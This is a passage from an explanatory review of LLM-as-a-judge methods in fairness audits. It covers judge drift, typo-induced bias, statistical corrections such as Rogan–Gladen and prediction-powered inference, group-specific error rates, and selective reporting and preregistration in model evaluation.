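A constant error matters less in a fairness audit than in a school. If the judge takes the same 189 points off the responses to Emily and Lakisha, the gap between their averages is unchanged. But a constant error can distort selection rates based on a cut-off, because a harsh enough judge would fail every response in both groups and make both rates zero. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on their human scores but failed on their scores from Amazon's Nova Lite. Adjusting Nova Lite's scores using 100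 human-marked essays reduced these false failures to 10%, but 16% of all essays now passed when they should have failed.

The error also sometimes varied with essay quality. On two of the four English essay sets, the judges scored weak essays too high relative to strong ones, which would shrink a real difference between groups. On a third set, the pattern was reversed.

New versions of a judge changed the scores in all five comparisons. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered them by 133 points. Like an update to the audited model, such a change can look like bias if it happens after one group's responses are scored and before the other's. An auditor can keep the judge's version constant, score the two responses in a pair close together in time, and periodically rescore a small fixed set of responses to detect changes. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were usually enough to reveal four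 of the five changes, but the smallest, of 19 points, required about 100. One judge became unavailable midway through the study, which is the risk NFHA had warned NIST about.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested the common belief that judges disagree because the rubric is unclear. An editor model split each rubric into separate criteria, found those on which five judges disagreed most, and rewrote them more clearly. As a control, the same model rewrote an equal number of criteria chosen at random from the rest. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses under a version-control tag before the evaluation, which they describe as self-registration.

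On a set of news summaries, the clearer rubric raised agreement among the judges from 0.58 to 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rewriting random criteria had no such effect. The clearer rubric did not improve agreement with human experts, though. The estimated change in the rank correlation was −0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021, so any improvement was small. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, neither kind of agreement rose by the amount the plan required.

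The main result therefore comes from one dataset and concerns the quality of summaries, not fairness. It is still a reason for caution when refining a fairness rubric until the judges agree, because their scores may reflect an interpretation that the experts don't share. Only human labels would show this.

### Typing errors that raise the bias score

Ryu and colleagues tested whether spelling mistakes change judges' decisions. Four judges read 3,822 responses to questions about two named people and decided whether each response supported one person, the other, or neither. One question was about which of two employees on a double shift lacked stamina, given only that one of them was exhausted by noon. The researchers then added typing errors to about three words in ten, which they consider close to real messages, and had the same judges decide again.

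| Judge | Changed from "neither" to one person | Changed from one person to "neither" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

With the clean text, Llama answered "neither" in 55% of cases, so it had similar numbers of chances to err in each direction. It changed about 11% of the neutral verdicts and 0.1% of the others. For GPT-5.4, the difference between the two directions was not statistically significant. The responses came from only 42 questions, so the result could have depended on a few unusual ones, but under a mixture of errors Llama's verdicts shifted towards choosing a person in 41 of the 42.

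The researchers call this fabricated bias, and they attribute it to the fact that a neutral verdict requires the whole text, while a fragment can be enough to pick a side. They also consider whether the errors reveal a bias that the judge had failed to detect in the clean text. They think this unlikely, because the errors add no content and the effect is strongest in the weakest judges. That seems right, although nobody checked with human readers that the damaged texts kept their meaning.

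Two other limitations weaken the title's claim more. The researchers did not check whether the person chosen was the one a stereotype would predict, so the judges may have become hastier without relying more on stereotypes. A judge might also have matched a misspelled name to the most similar option. The study does establish that weak judges choose one person over another more often when the text is messy.

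If one group's texts contain more errors or informal spellings, a weak judge may report more bias for that group regardless of their content. Many audits won't have this problem because most audited models write clean text. It matters when the judge scores text written by users, or when a model copies its user's informal style. An auditor can test for it by adding the same errors to a sample of responses from every group.

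### Judges and questions of value

Auditors have good reason not to use model judges for questions whose answers depend on values, such as whether a joke demeans a group or an account of a massacre is slanted. A judge may share the bias that the audit is looking for, especially if it comes from the same developer as the audited model. Its errors are hard to notice because other judges tend to make the same ones. Some questions also have no settled standard. Anthropic writes that nobody has agreed on a definition of political bias, and people should choose between definitions openly. The Qistas protocol accordingly leaves comparisons of tone and depth to human raters.

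One argument for keeping model judges is that they cost far less than human raters. Han and Kim paid $236.69 for 129,770 judge requests, about a fifth of a cent each. If a person needed 30 seconds per judgment and earned $20 an hour, the same number would take over 1,000 hours and cost about $21,600. Without that saving, audits of rare harms would not happen, because at the rate OpenAI reported, raters would have to read about 100,000 responses to find 100 harmful stereotypes. Model judges also spare users from having strangers read their chats. Human raters are an imperfect standard too, since they disagree on 15% of pairs.

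The two cases mostly concern different tasks, so the work could be divided between a judge and people. A judge can record whether a response refuses, names a salary or mentions an appeal, since a person can verify those answers quickly. For questions of value, a judge can select responses for people to assess. Those people should also read a random sample of the responses the judge did not select, to find out what it misses.

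That sample has to be large enough for each group separately. Suppose a model refuses 10% of requests from both Emily and Lakisha, and the judge recognises 90% of the refusals to Emily but only 60% to Lakisha. The audit would report refusal rates of 9% and 6%, even though the true rates are equal. Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the judge would still label more than 97% of all responses correctly.

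## Correcting group differences for scoring errors

An auditor who knows how often a judge errs on each group's responses can use simple algebra to correct much of the error in the measured group difference. In the refusal example, the judge missed some refusals but raised no false alarms, so dividing the reported rate for each name by the share of its refusals the judge caught (9% / 0.9 and 6% / 0.6) gives the true rate of 10% for both.

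### From the observed rate to the true rate

Most judges raise false alarms as well. Suppose the auditor wants to know what share of a model's answers are demeaning, and call the true share θ. The judge's sensitivity, Se, is the share of demeaning answers that it flags. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of harmless answers that it leaves alone. The share of all answers that it flags, *p*, is the sum of correct flags and false alarms:

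*p* = θ·Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

θ = (*p* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The denominator, Youden's J, is the rate at which the judge flags demeaning answers minus the rate at which it flags harmless ones. A perfect judge has a J of 1. At a J of 0, the judge flags both kinds at the same rate, so its labels contain no information and no formula can correct them.

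A judge can have high overall accuracy and still have a low J. If one answer in ten is demeaning, a judge that correctly labels 15% of demeaning answers and 95% of harmless ones is right 87% of the time, but its J is only 0.1. Because the formula divides by J, a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a 1.25-point error when J is 0.8 and a 10-point error when J is 0.1.

### When the judge errs more on one group

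Suppose 10% of the model's answers about Emily and 10% of those about Lakisha are demeaning. The judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both, but its specificity is 0.95 for Emily and 0.90 for Lakisha. It therefore flags 0.09 + 0.045 = 13.5% of the answers about Emily and 0.09 + 0.09 = 18.0% of those about Lakisha.

With 100 answers per name, this false gap of 4.5 points would be less than one standard error, and nobody would report it. With 10,000 answers per name, the standard error is about 0.5 points, so the same false gap would be more than eight standard errors and would look certain to be real.

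| Method | Emily | Lakisha | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw rates | 13.5% | 18.0% | 4.5 points |
| Each name corrected with its own error rates | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0 |
| Both corrected with Emily's error rates | 10.0% | 15.3% | 5.3 points |
| Both corrected with the average error rates | 7.3% | 12.7% | 5.5 points |

Using one set of error rates for both names divides the raw gap by J, because the shared terms cancel when the auditor subtracts one corrected rate from the other. The correction can therefore only enlarge the gap. This is appropriate if the judge treats both groups alike, because equal error rates shrink a true gap to J times its size. If the judge doesn't, the correction also magnifies the part of the gap that the judge's errors created, and can be worse than no correction at all.

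Checking the judge's overall accuracy would not have helped, since about 92% of its labels are correct. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) shows the same problem with two simulated annotators who are 93.6% and 93.8% accurate. One misses 25% of the positive cases in the first group and 1% in the second, while the other misses 3% and 30%, so they distort a comparison between the groups in opposite directions.

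When a harm is rare, a difference in specificity affects the measured gap between groups more than an equal difference in sensitivity. A five-point difference in specificity produced the 4.5-point gap above, but the same difference in sensitivity would have produced a gap of half a point, because sensitivity affects only the 10% of answers that are demeaning.

### What the correction costs

In practice the auditor has to estimate the error rates from a calibration set, and those estimates are uncertain too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give this approximate variance for a corrected rate:

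variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ + θ²·Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁] / J²

Here *n* is the number of responses the judge scored, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of harmless and demeaning responses in the calibration set. Scoring more responses by machine shrinks only the first term. If people label 400 responses per name in the worked example, the corrected gap has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The correction removes the false gap, but the audit could no longer reliably detect a real gap of that size.

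Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Ordinary confidence intervals around its raw rate almost never contained the true rate, whereas the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. For six models, they then used GPT-4.1-mini to judge which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. The correction brought the average error close to zero, but the intervals for a model's win rate were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

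They also found that, for all seven judges they tried on this task, the human labels would be better spent on estimating the rate directly, without a judge. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for models checking each other's answers to exam questions. Calibrating the judge saved human labels for only 6 of 56 pairs of models on a text exam and for none on an exam with images, even under favourable assumptions.

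### Adding human labels to machine labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes better use of the same labels. The judge scores every response, and people label a random sample. The estimate is the judge's rate over all responses plus the sample average of the human label minus the judge's label.

Suppose people label 400 of the responses about Lakisha and find 40 demeaning, while the judge flagged 72 of the same 400. The judge's rate is 8 points too high on this sample, so the auditor subtracts 8 from 18.0 and gets 10%. For Emily, people again find 40 of 400 and the judge flagged 54, so the auditor subtracts 3.5 from 13.5 and also gets 10%. This correction doesn't require estimating sensitivity or specificity, or dividing by J.

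A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge counts:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones, and here it is about 0.66 for Emily and 0.49 for Lakisha. With 10,000 machine-scored responses and 400 human labels per name, the methods compare like this:

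| Method | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.5 points, around a false gap of 4.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separately for each name | 2.4 points |
| Human labels alone | 2.1 points |
| PPI | 2.0 points |
| PPI++ | 1.6 points |

Rogan–Gladen is the least precise of the four unbiased methods, but it tolerates a calibration set whose mix of answers differs from the audit's. If the labelled responses come from an earlier audit in which half the answers were demeaning, PPI will be biased but Rogan–Gladen will not, as long as sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation. In a similar test in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 points, while a method that converts judge scores directly into expected human labels was off by up to 14 points.

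PPI needs a random sample, so labelling only the responses that look suspicious can bias its estimates. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) tested the effect of non-random sampling on chatbot conversations that users had rated for satisfaction. They made responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled, then analysed the samples as if they were random. The bias did not shrink as the number of labels grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. An auditor may sample flagged responses more heavily, but must then weight each label by one divided by its chance of selection, and must give unflagged responses some chance of selection too.

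All these methods correct the judge using human labels, so they can't remove the labellers' own biases. Hiding the names from the labellers is as useful as hiding them from the judge.

### A comparison with the wrong sign

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when two sides of a comparison share one set of error rates. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and two larger models judged whether each response was correct. Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. These are the estimates of its lead, in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the corrected ones:

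| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw rates | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The raw difference already had the wrong sign, and the shared correction moved the estimates further from the true lead. It multiplied the error by 2.2 with Mistral Large as judge and by 1.6 with Gemma 4 31B. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's, and dividing the raw difference of −12.7 by 0.38 gives almost exactly the −33.0 in the table. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections avoided a confident mistake only because their intervals were too wide to use. PPI++ recovered the right sign but overestimated the lead.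 An auditor who chose the method after seeing these results could report a large lead for either model, so the plan should name the method in advance.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each side, and the difference in J with its interval, before trusting a shared correction. A clear difference is a good reason to reject the shared correction, but failing to find one does little to show that the correction is sound. On maths questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction still showed Gemma clearly behind, by 8.9 and 5.7 points. Measured rates can also differ when J is identical. For example, a judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.90 for one group, and sensitivity 0.85 and specificity 0.95 for the other, has a J of 0.8 for both, but if the true rate is 10% in each group, the measured rates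 are 18% and 13%.

The experiments by Lee and colleagues and by Fiedler compare models, not groups of people, so applying their results to groups is an inference. The algebra is the same, but the problem may differ in size. In a matched-pair audit, one model writes both sets of responses, often in nearly the same words, so a judge's error rates probably differ less between names than they did between Gemma and Qwen.

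Researchers sometimes use the same error rates for different groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar points. The study assumed that the judge's sensitivity and specificity, estimated on a calibration set built around AI reviews, were the same for pairs of human reviewers. It calls this assumption plausible but untested.

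### Do judges' errors differ between groups?

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) provides the clearest direct evidence. It tested four language models on sentences from HateCheck, a published test of hate speech detection that uses the same 421 templates for each of seven groups. The average of sensitivity and specificity was above 0.95 for every model, but Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the version about trans people as hate speech. Adding a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not reliably close the gap.

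GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, but much of the difference arose because only some groups' sentences included reclaimed slurs. On identical templates, the excess for Black people was 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8, and most differences in false alarms between groups disappeared. The study therefore gives strong evidence that sensitivity differs between groups, but much weaker evidence that specificity does. Unequal specificity distorts group comparisons more when harms are rare. If 10% of real posts about each group were hateful, Hy4's tendency to miss hate against women would lower the reported rate for women by only about 0.8 points.

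*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) found larger differences. It used a version of Gemma 3 trained to mark essays to score 12,100 English test essays that human raters had already sorted into low, medium and high bands. The model recognised 85.6% of the high-band essays by German speakers and 51.6% of those by Japanese speakers. Within every band, it scored writers with European first languages 0.2 to 0.3 points higher, on a five-point scale, than writers with East Asian ones. Some of this difference could be accurate marking, because the bands are broad and the German speakers' essays may cluster near the top of each. Gayed can't separate that explanation from bias because the public data don't include the exact human scores.

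Scoring accuracy can also vary with dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested 17 reward models, which score responses during the training of other models. The reward models predicted human preferences about four percentage points less accurately for texts in African American Language than for matching texts in White Mainstream English, and the drop was significant for 12 of the 17.

Other studies found little difference in scoring errors between groups. In *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025), most models marked essays about equally well whatever the writer's race or age, with differences of up to 5% on two types of essay. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found that a judge's agreement with people varied with the group under attack, but no group did consistently better or worse. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid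 Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found mostly similar error rates across the demographic groups of the people doing the labelling, though on one dataset the model disagreed with Black raters 38% of the time and with other ethnic groups 23% to 30% of the time.

An auditor can't predict from these results which group's responses a new judge will score incorrectly, if any, so the auditor has to estimate the error rates from the audit's own responses.

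### Dividing the labelling budget

To estimate a difference between two groups most precisely, labels should be allocated in proportion to the standard deviation of each group's error after correction. In the worked example, that means 368 labels for Emily and 432 for Lakisha, which is hardly better than 400 each. If the standard deviation were three times as large for one group, that group should get three quarters of the labels, and the variance would be a fifth lower than with an even split. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) reports simulations consistent with this. Correcting each group separately helped when the judge's bias or noise differed between groups, and uneven allocation helped further when the noise differed.

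The Rogan–Gladen correction also requires deciding how many harmless and how many demeaning responses to label. By the formula in Choi and colleagues, the best ratio for Lakisha is nine harmless responses to one demeaning response, which is also the average ratio in a random sample. Collecting equal numbers would waste labels here, because most of the uncertainty comes from false alarms among the harmless majority.

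Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, instead choose individual cases for human labeling, giving each a probability based on how uncertain the model's prediction is and how much the case matters to the comparison. They tested the method on chest X-rays, comparing the odds of an enlarged heart in patients above and below 40. At best, the estimate was about as precise as one from nearly three times as many randomly chosen labels. Nobody has shown a gain of that size in an audit of text.

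With matched pairs, a simpler improvement is to have people label both responses. The auditor can then compare the gap in the human labels with the gap in the judge's scores on the same pairs, and any mistake the judge makes on both responses cancels out. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, used this approach to compare prompts. Six models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists, and an automatic scorer counted unsupported claims. The scorer found 9.3 percentage points more of them after a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than after a neutral one. When another rater labelled the same 300 pairs, the difference was 2.3 points, and its interval included zero.

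Crayton also applied a separate Rogan–Gladen correction to each prompt in a different pair, using 48 labels per prompt. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Because the reference rater was itself a language model, the study shows how two scorers can disagree about a comparison but cannot establish which one is right.

Audits that cover many groups may have only a few labels for each. Kawano and colleagues deal with this by pulling each group's estimate towards a value predicted from all the groups, and pulling harder where labels are scarce. This made the estimates more accurate on average in their tests, which covered types of task and conversation. In a fairness audit, however, it will make a small group that really is treated differently look more like the others, so the auditor should report the unadjusted estimates as well.

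### Calibrating the judge's confidence by group

If a judge gives a probability instead of a yes or no, the auditor can correct the probabilities. Of the responses about Lakisha that the judge rates 80% likely to be demeaning, people should find about 80% demeaning, and the same should hold for responses about Emily. Multicalibration extends this requirement to every probability level and to many overlapping groups, such as Black women, older users and people writing in dialect.

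*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies the idea to judges that choose between two answers. After the judge gives its confidence, a second program looks for groups in which that confidence is systematically too high or too low, and adjusts it. The program can find some of these patterns without a list of groups, but the mathematical guarantee is stronger for groups that the auditor names. On five datasets, the method reduced calibration errors and made the judge more accurate. The groups tested were defined by the order of the answers, their length and the model that wrote them, so the method's value for demographic groups is still unknown. The method also needs human-labelled examples from every group it is meant to protect.

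## Selective reporting and the freedom to re-run

An auditor who runs the résumé audit twenty ways and publishes only one of them can mislead readers, even if the auditor has corrected the judge's errors and every published score and interval is right.

Twenty versions would cost very little. At the prices in the pain audit by Young and Matthews, twenty full runs of one hosted model would usually have cost between $1.40 and about $136. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) compares experiments on language models, which are cheap and leave nearly everything open to choice, with two older kinds of research. Experiments on people also leave many choices open, but recruiting participants is slow and expensive, so few researchers can try every option. Standard machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but everyone uses the same questions and scoring.

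### Choices that can move the result

Most of these examples come from audits described in earlier sections:

| Choice | Tends to bring out a gap | Tends to hide a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Detail in the request | Little information besides the name | A reference price or similar anchor |
| Format | Applications of different quality | Identical applications side by side, which tie |
| Cue | Whichever cue gives the largest gap | Names the model rarely links to a group |
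| Refusals | Count them as rejections | Leave them out |
| Metric | The ratio of two low rates | The difference in percentage points |
| Sample | Many repeats, treated as independent | Too few items, then "no significant difference" |

An auditor can give a respectable reason for almost any of these except treating repeats as independent.

Even changes too minor for anyone to think of justifying can affect an audit's results. *BiAxisBias* (2026) put the same question to eight models in five equivalent wordings, and each model's bias score varied by 5 to 14 percentage points between wordings. Across three different wordings, 10.5% of individual answers changed, but 6.3% also changed across three identical requests, so much of the instability was present without any rewording.

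The prompt given to a judge can matter just as much. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), the model Mistral labelled texts by their stance on abortion. The share it labelled as opposed was 37.1% when the prompt stressed safety and 53.9% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. An analyst could have defended either prompt, but both results were below the 67.5% found in the reference labels.

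Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull later estimates towards it. The versions differed in choices such as the model, the system prompt and the treatment of outliers. Some showed strong anchoring, some none, and some the reverse. A researcher could pick three models from different developers that happened to agree and present them as a robustness check.

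Even re-running an unchanged evaluation can give an analyst different results to choose from. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, and ran the same setup three times at temperature zero. The overall score moved by about one point, but an average of 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome (win, loss or tie) between any two runs. One of the two models, GPT-4.1 mini, ranked 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 models in the three runs. An analyst who kept only the second run could report 7th place without altering any data.

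Yorke also asked the judge for a verdict without reasoning and removed several other instructions, which raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%. In a fairness audit that counts wins for each group, extra ties could make a real gap look smaller.

Readers usually can't reconstruct such choices from the published paper. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), a review of how researchers use these models, found inconsistent reporting of models and settings. It adds that readers can't check for bias from discarded responses unless researchers say what they discarded and why.

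### Who gains from which answer

Trying different analyses until one gives a significant result is called p-hacking. In most sciences the pressure is to find an effect, because journals prefer positive findings. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, point out that in fairness research there is pressure both to find bias and to find none. Developers and the employers that use their tools gain from a finding of no bias. Critics, claimants in lawsuits and rival developers gain from a large gap. Researchers and journals gain from surprising results, which have usually been gaps, but a null result can be just as publishable where everyone expects bias.

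Correcting for multiple tests, the standard remedy for p-hacking, can also be used to hide a gap. Meding and Hagendorff tested a classifier that predicted patients' use of medical care, and compared its errors across 134 yes-or-no attributes. The racial gap in equal opportunity, one of their measures, was 12.1 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 23.8. After a Bonferroni correction for 134 tests, the interval included zero. The correction is appropriate for someone who searched all 134 attributes for a gap. But a developer who wanted to hide a racial gap could add 133 attributes that nobody asked about, apply the same correction and report that the gap is not significant.

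Meding and Hagendorff call a search across groups or attributes *intra-metric* fairness hacking. In the *inter-metric* kind, the analyst searches across definitions of fairness. On the same medical data, four of twelve metrics pointed to bias against White people and eight to bias against Black people. (These are directions only, and not all of the differences need be statistically clear.)

Meding and Hagendorff's best-known example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than White ones to have received a medium or high risk score. The developer, Northpointe, replied that any given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both statements were true, and a tool generally can't satisfy both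 definitions of fairness when two groups reoffend at different rates. Meding and Hagendorff don't accuse either side of hacking, but the case shows that a correction for multiple tests can't help here, because neither result was due to chance. The auditor has to choose a definition and defend it before seeing the numbers.

### Wrong conclusions without any intent

Researchers call it "LLM hacking" when the choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion, whether or not anyone intended it. A large test used 18 models on 37 labelling tasks from published social science, with at least five prompts per task. The researchers used the labels to make 2,361 comparisons, each between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They checked whether the models' labels led to the same conclusions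 as human labels.

The error rate, averaged over cases with and without a real difference, was about 31% for the best models and about 50% for the smallest. GPT-4o found a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. When the human labels showed a difference, GPT-4o missed it 32% of the time and reversed its direction 4% of the time.

Deliberate manipulation was easy. In 94.4% of the cases with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false one. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. With only the seven best models, the first two figures were still close to 70%. We should expect high figures with 90 or more combinations to choose from, but an auditor can easily try that many.

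These models are old, and newer ones probably label more accurately. The human labels were not a perfect standard either, because a non-significant difference does not prove equality. Still, the results are relevant to audits, because an auditor also compares labelled texts from two groups after a judge has scored the responses about Emily and Lakisha. Human labels gave the best protection against false differences. Statistical corrections that combine human and machine labels also reduced false differences, but missed more real ones.

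### Reporting every reasonable analysis

Instead of defending one set of choices, an analyst can run every combination, which is called a multiverse analysis. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) adapted this method to fairness. They used ordinary classifiers that predicted which low-income Americans had public health insurance. Combining nine design decisions in every possible way gave 61,440 versions, and they evaluated each one in 28 ways. Each evaluation compared White people with everyone else or compared all racial groups separately, kept or dropped small groups, and used the full test data or one of six subsets (2 × 2 × 7 = 28).

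The fairness score was the largest difference between groups in true-positive or false-positive rates, so 0 was perfect and 1 was the worst. For 94.51% of the models, changing only the evaluation moved the score by at least 0.9. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 under the main evaluation and 0 under another.

Some of that spread is probably noise. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, and a group of two or three people can easily have an error rate of 0% or 100%. When the score is the largest difference between any two groups, one tiny group can determine it. But an auditor who wanted a clean result could exploit that noise as easily as any other source of variation.

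For the résumé audit, the auditor would report the gap for all 18 combinations of format, cue and context, so readers could see whether the headline figure is typical. But someone has to choose this grid of combinations, and adding a dozen formats in which candidates nearly always tie would pull the typical gap towards zero. Vaccaro proposes registering the grid and the rule for combining the results, and reporting every cell.

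Whether to report every metric is a harder question. Meding and Hagendorff doubt that analysts should, because different fairness metrics express different and sometimes contradictory ideas of what is fair. That seems right. Unlike wordings of the same instruction, whose results should be reported together, definitions of fairness aren't interchangeable, so an average across them isn't useful.

### What developers leave out

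Developers run many tests that outsiders never see. Carro and colleagues looked at recent system cards from some of the largest developers and found very little about why the developers had chosen the reported tests or whether they had run others. A reader can notice that a fairness test has disappeared from one card to the next, but can't tell whether the developer stopped running it or withheld a result it disliked.

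The clearest evidence of selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by general quality. Members of the public compare answers from two anonymous models, and their votes determine each model's score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers could test several versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

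Choosing the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result even when the model versions are identical. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Each 95% interval extended about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models in between.

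Several members of the team disclosed that they worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the organizers at LMArena objected that the intervals for the two identical submissions overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise, and that any developer may test as many private versions as capacity allows. The first point is correct but doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer can exploit ordinary noise by keeping the best score.

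The rules have since become stricter. Under a policy dated April 30, 2026, Arena (2026) requires developers to confirm in writing that they will release the same version it tests beforehand. This prevents a developer from selling a different model from the one ranked, but readers can't tell from the confirmation alone how many other versions the developer tried.

A developer could do the same with fairness by measuring the gap between Emily and Lakisha for 27 candidate versions and publishing the smallest. It is sensible to release the version with the smallest gap, but the measurement used to select it makes that version look fairer than it is. The published figure should therefore come from a new test of the chosen version.

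### Why ordinary registration is weak here

Other sciences adopted registration after finding that many published results did not replicate. Vaccaro describes a 2015 psychology project in which 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. The effects in the replications were about half as large as in the originals.

Some journals now go further than registration and offer registered reports. The journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before the researchers collect any data, so it can't reject the paper because of a disappointing result. Vaccaro cites several comparisons, including one by Scheel and colleagues from 2021, in which preregistered studies tended to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. If registration reduces selective reporting, we would expect this pattern. But researchers choose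 whether to register, and those who do may also be testing less obvious ideas, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of registration.

Registration also depends on someone comparing the paper with the plan. Morla and colleagues disclosed that they changed how they counted tests in *AgentFairBench*. If they hadn't, only readers who checked the original plan would have known about the change. Vaccaro notes that journals increasingly expect researchers to disclose such departures in studies of people, but that norms for AI experiments are less developed.

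The larger problem is that registration works best when the data don't yet exist. A psychologist who registers a study before recruiting anyone can't know how the participants will respond, but an auditor can query a public model before registering, which allows the covert "post-registration" that Carro and colleagues describe. Vaccaro quotes a group of economists who conclude that registration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, and replies that registration is more necessary when experiments are cheap.

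In a registration template, Vaccaro therefore asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, and to confirm that they have not begun collecting data. This helps honest researchers, who may not realize that choosing the fifteenth prompt because it "worked" has biased the result. It does little about dishonest researchers beyond recording their false statements.

### Registering for the next model

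Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to make the data unavailable again. Researchers settle their prompts, settings and analysis on current models, then register these choices and a rule for which future models are eligible. They run the study on the first eligible model released afterwards, so nobody outside its developer can have tuned the study to it.

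They tested the idea on two questions with known answers. In the first task, models labelled 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. The reviews predate widely available language models, so the true AI share is taken to be zero. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. Nothing had happened between the two days, so the second day should have fewer calories about half the time.

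The researchers tried 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some configurations had slanted instructions, such as a hint that polished writing suggests AI. Others changed only the temperature or put ten items in one request. A configuration counted as a successful manipulation if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. The researchers tested whether a configuration that succeeded on one model would succeed again on the next.

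| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Successful manipulations | 23 | 44 |
| Failed on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% interval for that share | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice, registering the protocol on March 25, 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Seven configurations had succeeded on GPT-5.4, the last model before registration, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 49% to 97%. The researchers disclose that GPT-5.4 was not among the pilot models listed in the registration. Counting from the model before it, GPT-5.3, would have given five failures out of five, so this departure from the registration did not raise the failure rate.

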